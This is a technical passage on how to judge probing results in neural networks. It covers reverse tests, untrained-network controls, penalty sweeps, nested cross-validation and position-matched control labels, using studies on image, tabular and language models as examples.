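On three standard sets of computer-generated images, the reverse test often gave the untrained network a higher score than the trained one. For dSprites, which shows simple shapes on a plain background, the ordinary probe scored 0.42 on trained DINOv3 and 0.16 on its untrained twin, but the reverse test scored 0.09 on the trained network and 0.61 on the twin. The twin's activations varied along little more than one direction, and most of that variation followed simple properties of the shape.

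The comparison can also depend on how the properties are encoded. On 3D Shapes, trained DINOv3 scored 0.56 below its twin on the reverse test when cyclic properties were encoded as sine and cosine pairs, but 0.08 above it when every property was a plain index. The sign of the difference changed in two of the six combinations of transformer and dataset.

Results on photographs of faces were closer to those on SVG-World. With 40 yes-or-no attributes from the CelebA dataset, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 0.28 to 0.36 of their ceilings, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for their twins. The ordinary probes also scored higher on the trained networks, with an R² of about 0.4 compared with about 0.1 on the twins, but they used a fixed penalty, which may again have lowered the twins' scores.

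### What a low reverse score means

A low reverse score does not show that a property is absent. If a network stores 100 uncorrelated properties in 100 activations of equal variance, each property has a reverse R² of 0.01, even though a probe can read it perfectly. Kutluozen and colleagues accept this and say that a low score rules out only a linear world model of the chosen properties. There is little reason to expect the positions of six figures to account for most of the variance in a general-purpose image model. Within the DINOv3 family, the large model gives better predictions than the small one but has a lower reverse score.

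A low score also does not show that a property is unimportant to the network. The ridge direction for birth years in Llama-2-7B affected the model's answers, although variance along it was thousands of times smaller than along the leading principal direction. Kutluozen and colleagues expect directions from networks with low scores to work less well for steering on unfamiliar inputs, but have not tested this.

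An ordinary probe can also fail when the network does represent the concept. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a network may represent more concepts than it has activations by letting their directions overlap. The activations are then a linear mixture of the concepts, but a linear probe may be unable to separate the concepts.

### The untrained twin as a practical control

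The random-feature argument applies to networks that are wide enough, but it does not establish whether a particular network is wide enough. Probes on untrained DINOv3 models with 384, 768 and 1,024 activations scored 0.45, 0.66 and 0.74 respectively. This rise is consistent with the argument, though the larger models differ in more than width. At these sizes, probes on random features scored well below those on the trained network. To find out how well random features perform for a particular network, researchers therefore have to probe an untrained version of it, as in the EEG comparisons.

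Sometimes a probe on an untrained network scores almost as well as one on the trained network. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that designs molecules for properties such as size and drug-likeness. With shuffled labels, the classification probes fell to chance, so memorisation did not explain their scores. But a probe on an untrained twin predicted drug-likeness with an R² of 0.581, against 0.586 for the trained network, and the trained network's advantage was no more than 0.036 on any property. The study used only one set of random weights. Only the trained network could generate high-scoring molecules, so training had clearly changed it, but the probes could not detect what it had learned.

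In other cases the untrained copy does much worse. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched language models for features that a few activations can identify. In untrained copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidates reached the study's threshold of 0.75, while in Mistral 7B, 11 did.

### Coordinate changes and nonlinear probes

Under mild conditions, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two networks give identical output scores for every input, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant shift.

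The reverse score depends on the units of the activations, so networks with identical behaviour can have different scores. Networks A and B in the earlier example could produce the same outputs if B's next layer used a weight one third as large for the first activation. An ordinary unpenalised probe would give the same predictions for both, but the reverse score would rise from 0.17 to 0.64. In practice, standardising the activations changed little for DINOv3 base on SVG-World, where the score went from 0.181 to 0.175.

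Counts of directions have the same weakness. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that an invertible change of coordinates can make a repeated-deletion procedure remove two directions instead of one, without changing the information in the activations.

Lee and Kondor use the same symmetry to decide which nonlinear probes are principled. After any such change of coordinates, each probe in the family must have a counterpart, also in the family, that gives each input the same score as before. The family must also be a linear space with finitely many dimensions, which limits how much a probe can compute by itself. The only families that meet both conditions are polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes have degree one, and quadratic probes add squares and products of pairs of activations.

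A quadratic probe can detect whether two hidden values of +1 or −1 are equal, because their product is +1 only when they match. When the values were mixed into 64 activations, a linear probe was right 50.1% of the time and a quadratic probe 100%. But a full quadratic probe on 4,096 activations would have about 8.4 million weights, so Lee and Kondor favour a smaller version built around a single product of two linear scores. For subject-verb agreement in the language model Pythia-160m, the smaller probe raised AUC from 0.740 to 0.930 when its inputs were the scores of simpler grammatical probes.

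The theorem is a weaker argument against neural-network probes than it may seem. A probe with one hidden layer can absorb a change of coordinates into its first set of weights, so it meets the symmetry condition. It fails the other condition because the sum of two such probes is generally a wider probe. Lee and Kondor's single-product probes fail that condition for a similar reason, although they are all quadratic polynomials.

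Even if a probe family is stable under coordinate changes, the fitted probe may still change. When Lee and Kondor retrained probes after 20 random coordinate changes, the standard deviation of AUC was 0.0008 for linear probes, 0.0011 for single-product probes and 0.19 for small neural networks. Even a linear probe can change if it is fitted with a ridge penalty. Jin and colleagues explain that the original penalty generally becomes a different quadratic function of the weights in the new coordinates, which a ridge penalty there cannot match at any λ. Standardisation changes ridge probes for the same reason.

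The symmetry is exact only at the final layer, whereas many probing studies use middle layers. Choosing a principled probe family also does not remove the need for comparison with an untrained copy of the network. In the experiment with two hidden values, the quadratic probe scored 100% even though a random map had produced the 64 activations.

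## Findings that survived a sweep or matched controls

In four studies from 2026, the main result held when the researchers swept the penalty, used nested cross-validation or trained control probes. How strongly each check supports the result depends on what it varied.

### A jump at every penalty

Tabular foundation models classify the rows of a table without training on that table. The user supplies labelled and unlabelled rows, and the network predicts the missing labels. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used logistic probes to find where the classes become linearly decodable in one such model, TabPFNv2, which has 12 layers numbered from 0. With C fixed at 1, average probe accuracy over 49 datasets rose from 0.467 at layer 8 to 0.780 at layer 9.

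They then refitted the probes on 45 datasets, with five values of C and five random seeds. Within each row of the table, the activations are the same, so only the penalty differs.

| Layer | C = 0.01 | C = 0.1 | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.326 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| 8 | 0.483 | 0.481 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.460 |
| 9 | 0.804 | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.773 | 0.772 |
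| Jump from 8 to 9 | 0.321 | 0.297 | 0.291 | 0.296 | 0.312 |
| 11 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.609 |

The jump stays between 0.291 and 0.321 while C changes by a factor of 10,000. Testing a wide range of C is useful because the datasets have between 150 and 2,000 rows, so the same C gives a different penalty per example on each dataset.

The strongest penalty gave the highest accuracy at 12 of the 13 stages tested (the input and the 12 layers), so the best penalty may lie outside the grid. With an extremely strong penalty, a logistic probe with an unpenalised constant always predicts the most common class. That guess is right 49.9% of the time on average over the 49 datasets, while the probe on layer 0 is right only about 30% of the time, so a stronger penalty would probably help the earliest layers most. Layer 8 is already close to 0.5, so a jump of about 0.3 would remain.

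A low score can be just as stable, as in the last row. At layer 11, the probes score about 0.61 to 0.62 at every penalty in the sweep, yet the model's own output head, which reads the final activations, classifies 85.4% of queries correctly. A low score that stays flat across the sweep is therefore not evidence that the information is missing.

### The same score from different training images

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, probed a version of the image model DINOv3 trained to tell individual gorillas apart. The training labels gave only each animal's identity, but a logistic probe predicted sex with an AUC of up to 0.91 on gorillas that were not used to train either the probe or the gorilla model. Changing the penalty moved this AUC by only 0.008 on average across the second half of the network, though it did change which training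 images made up the probe.

Both results can be true because a penalised logistic probe is a weighted sum of its training examples. Setting the gradient of the logistic objective to zero gives

w = (1/(λn)) Σᵢ yᵢ (1 − pᵢ) aᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of image i. An image counts for more if the probe is unsure about it. A weak penalty allows large weights, so pᵢ is close to 1 for easy images and they almost drop out of the sum. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, so the probe is unsure about every image and the easy ones count too.

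In an invented example, the activations have a single coordinate. Two images of males are at 1 and 10, and two of females are at −1 and −10. The images at ±10 are the easy ones.

| λ | Weight | Share of the weight from easy images | Share from hard images | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.02 | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.32 | 0.6 | 7% | 93% | 1 |

Both probes point in the same direction and rank the images identically, but one comes mostly from the easy images and the other mostly from the hard ones. Something similar can happen in a real network when many training images carry nearly the same information. Nolting and colleagues found this kind of redundancy. Leaving out all the images of any one gorilla changed the AUC by at most 0.016.

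The stable AUC therefore supports the claim that sex is decodable, but not claims about which images shape the probe. The study reports that blackbacks, maturing males that can be hard to tell from adult females, are four times as common among the images that make up the probe as in the training set. By the formula above, a weaker penalty should increase this figure and a stronger one reduce it, so it should also be measured across a range of penalties. However, the same ten individuals were the most over-represented with a support vector machine, a different linear classifier.

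The AUC is also flat only within the range of penalties tried. As λ increases indefinitely, the logistic probe's direction approaches the difference between the class means, which reached an AUC of at most 0.77 for sex. The sweep moved the AUC by 0.008, so it cannot have come close to that limit.

### What a flat sweep rules out

A flat sweep shows that the score did not depend on a lucky penalty within the range tried, but, as with the lie detectors, it cannot reveal a confound. When Nolting and colleagues repeated their analysis on polar bears, two of the zoos housed only females, so the background of an image could indicate the bear's sex. A probe that relied on the background could score well at every penalty. They tested for this by holding out a whole zoo and reached an AUC of 1.0, but the held-out set contained only two bears. With the gorillas, maps of the image regions that influenced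 the probe often highlighted an infant that a female was nursing, which is correlated with being female but is not part of the animal's own appearance.

The tabular study has a different kind of possible confound. Its main text describes scoring the probes on query rows, but its appendix describes scoring them on a held-out fifth of the context rows. The network receives the context rows' labels as input, so if the appendix is right, the jump at layer 9 could mark where the network makes the supplied labels linearly readable, rather than where it predicts unknown ones.

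A flat sweep also does not show whether training produced the information the probe finds. The sex probe did about as well on the original DINOv3 as on the version trained on gorillas, so learning to identify gorillas did not create the information. Measuring how much of it came from DINOv3's original training would require probing an untrained copy.

Two properties that are about equally decodable can differ in how strong the evidence is that the network uses them. Nolting and colleagues shifted the activations of each gorilla image towards the opposite sex and checked which other gorilla's images were then the closest match. The match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24% of images, compared with less than 4% for shifts in random directions. The age probe's peak AUC, 0.89, was nearly as high as the sex probe's, but shifts along the age direction had a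 substantial effect only once they also moved many images outside the normal range of the network's outputs.

Biloš and colleagues tested whether TabPFNv2 uses what the probes detect by making its layer 9 attend equally to all context rows. Accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.488, about the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The model evidently depends on the attention pattern at the layer where the probes improve, but this does not single out layer 9, because removing the feed-forward part of any layer also lowered accuracy to about the same level.

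### Nested cross-validation against a fixed setting

A sweep tests whether a score depends on a setting, but choosing the best setting can inflate the score. Nested cross-validation checks for that inflation. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used it to check probes that distinguish correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. They reduced the activations to a few directions with partial least squares, the method Heinzerling and Inui used for birth years, and fitted a logistic probe to the positions along those directions. In the nested version, they used the inner folds to choose the number of directions from ten candidates.

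| Model | Nested | Ordinary, 8 directions | Ordinary, 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 | 0.761 | 0.786 |

Cho and colleagues compared the nested scores with the ordinary scores for 8 directions and concluded that choosing settings had not inflated their results. But the ordinary run fixed the number of directions at 8 in advance instead of choosing the best of several candidates, so its score contains none of the selection bias they wanted to measure. For GPT-2-Large, for example, the nested score is higher because the inner folds could choose fewer than 8 directions, which suits this model better.

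Measuring the bias would require comparing the nested score with the highest ordinary score among the same ten candidates. A rough comparison is possible with the ordinary scores for 5 directions, which are in another table in the study. The ordinary score is 0.011 above the nested score for Qwen2-7B and 0.002 below it for GPT-2-Large. The highest ordinary score among all ten candidates could be slightly higher, but these differences are small next to the standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 between folds.

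The test may also have left out the choice of layer. According to the main text, the inner folds chose the layer, but the appendix lists only numbers of directions. The study's highest AUC for Qwen2-7B, 0.94, comes from the best of 28 layers. A rough calculation shows that picking the best layer cannot explain an AUC this high. With 817 correct and 817 incorrect answers, Hai and Li's formula gives the AUC of a useless layer a standard deviation of 0.014, so the best of 28 independent useless layers would average about 0.53. The finding that correctness is decodable therefore stands because the signal is so large, even though the cross-validation check did not test what it was meant to.

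The controls for confounds vary in strength. A probe that used only answer length scored 0.54, so length explains little. Cho and colleagues also trained probes on the original answers and tested them on reworded answers to new questions, where the AUC was 0.926. But the rewording only added a phrase such as "To be precise" before the same answer, and the probe uses the activations at the last token, so this control shows little about whether the probe responds to the wording of the answer itself.

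The result also depends on the training data. A Qwen2-7B probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUC of 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the average to 0.905.

### Control labels matched by position

Mehrafarin and Konstas used the most complete protocol of the four studies. Their probes predict whether an activation vector from a chain of reasoning will "recover" the right answer when copied into a run that asks only for the answer. They standardised the activations and chose among eight penalties by nested cross-validation on AUC. They balanced the training classes by randomly dropping vectors that failed to recover the answer, but scored every vector in each held-out fold and pooled the scores into one AUC per task and layer. They ran the solver until the gradient was almost zero, which avoids the incomplete training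 that distorted the seizure comparisons.

A probe could still do well just by recognising where in the chain a vector came from, because earlier vectors recover the answer more often than later ones. The original control tasks gave each word a random label, which would not test for this. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead made two sets of control labels based on position. An invented example with three questions shows how they work:

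| Question | Position | Real label | Fixed per position | Shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | recovers | recovers | fails |
| B | 1 | recovers | recovers | recovers |
| C | 1 | fails | recovers | recovers |
| A | 50 | fails | fails | fails |
| B | 50 | recovers | fails | fails |
| C | 50 | fails | fails | recovers |

With fixed labels, every vector at a position gets the same random label, so a control probe can beat chance only by recognising positions. Shuffling the labels within each position preserves the success rate there, here two in three at position 1 and one in three at position 50, but randomises which questions are labelled as successes. A control probe can then beat chance only by predicting those rates.

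On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe for LLaMA 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.773. Its selectivity was 0.219 against the fixed labels and 0.199 against the shuffled ones, so the control probes scored 0.554 and 0.574 respectively. Knowing the position helps, but the control probes gained little from it.

Across 25 tasks, the average AUC was 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B, with average selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263 against the shuffled labels. Position mattered more on some tasks, such as Multistep Arithmetic, where LLaMA's control probe reached 0.699 with shuffled labels, compared with 0.879 for the real probe. The Qwen probe failed on Causal Judgement, scoring only 0.524, slightly below its control with fixed labels.

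### A separate penalty for the control probe

Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each control probe the penalty they had chosen for the real probe in the same fold. One argument for this is that the penalty is part of the probe, and selectivity is supposed to show what that probe can learn from other labels. Because both probes have the same penalty, any difference in their AUC must come from the labels.

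But the controls are also meant to show how much of the real score could come from position, so the real score should be compared with that of the best position-based predictor. The shuffled control labels carry a weaker signal than the real labels, so they probably need a stronger penalty. If the control probe uses the penalty chosen for the real labels, it may fit noise and score too low on held-out data, which would make selectivity too high. For example, if tuning the control's penalty separately raised its GSM8K score from 0.574 to 0.62, selectivity would fall from 0.199 to 0.153.

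A stricter test would choose the control's penalty by the same nested cross-validation, using the control labels. This would take 33 fits per fold (eight penalties times four inner folds, plus the refit) instead of one. For the shuffled labels, a simpler check needs no probe or penalty. Researchers could estimate each position's success rate on the training folds, use these rates as scores and compute the AUC. No predictor can do better than the position's success rate, because the labels at each position are in random order. If this AUC were well below 0.773, the choice of penalty for the control could not explain the GSM8K result.

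### Easy and hard questions

Neither set of control labels accounts for question difficulty. Shuffling within a position mixes labels from different questions, so it also removes any link between a question and its success rate. Suppose vectors recover the answer 46% of the time on half of the questions and 6% on the other half, which averages to 26%, the rate for LLaMA on GSM8K. A probe that could only tell the easier questions from the harder ones would have an AUC of 0.76. If position made no difference, a control probe with shuffled labels would score about 0.5. Selectivity would then be high even though the original probe could not tell a recovering vector from a failed one within the same chain.

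Computing the AUC separately for each question would test this, because each vector would then be compared only with others from the same chain. On GSM8K, 97% of LLaMA's chains contain both recovering and failed vectors, so few questions would drop out.

The study's interventions offer some evidence that recovering and failed vectors differ within a question. Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the last activation vector of a prompt that asks only for the answer towards the mean of the same question's recovering vectors. This raised LLaMA's accuracy on GSM8K from 9% to 73%, while rotating towards the mean of the failed vectors lowered it to 6%. Both means come from the same question, so its difficulty cannot explain the contrast. But the recovering vectors had already produced the right answer when copied individually, which makes their mean's success less surprising.

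These rotations used a separate direction for each question, whereas the probe learns one direction for a whole task. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task matches the probe more closely. Using it raised LLaMA's accuracy on GSM8K from 9% to 32%, but average accuracy over the 25 tasks stayed at 46%, even though the researchers had built each direction from the questions they tested it on.
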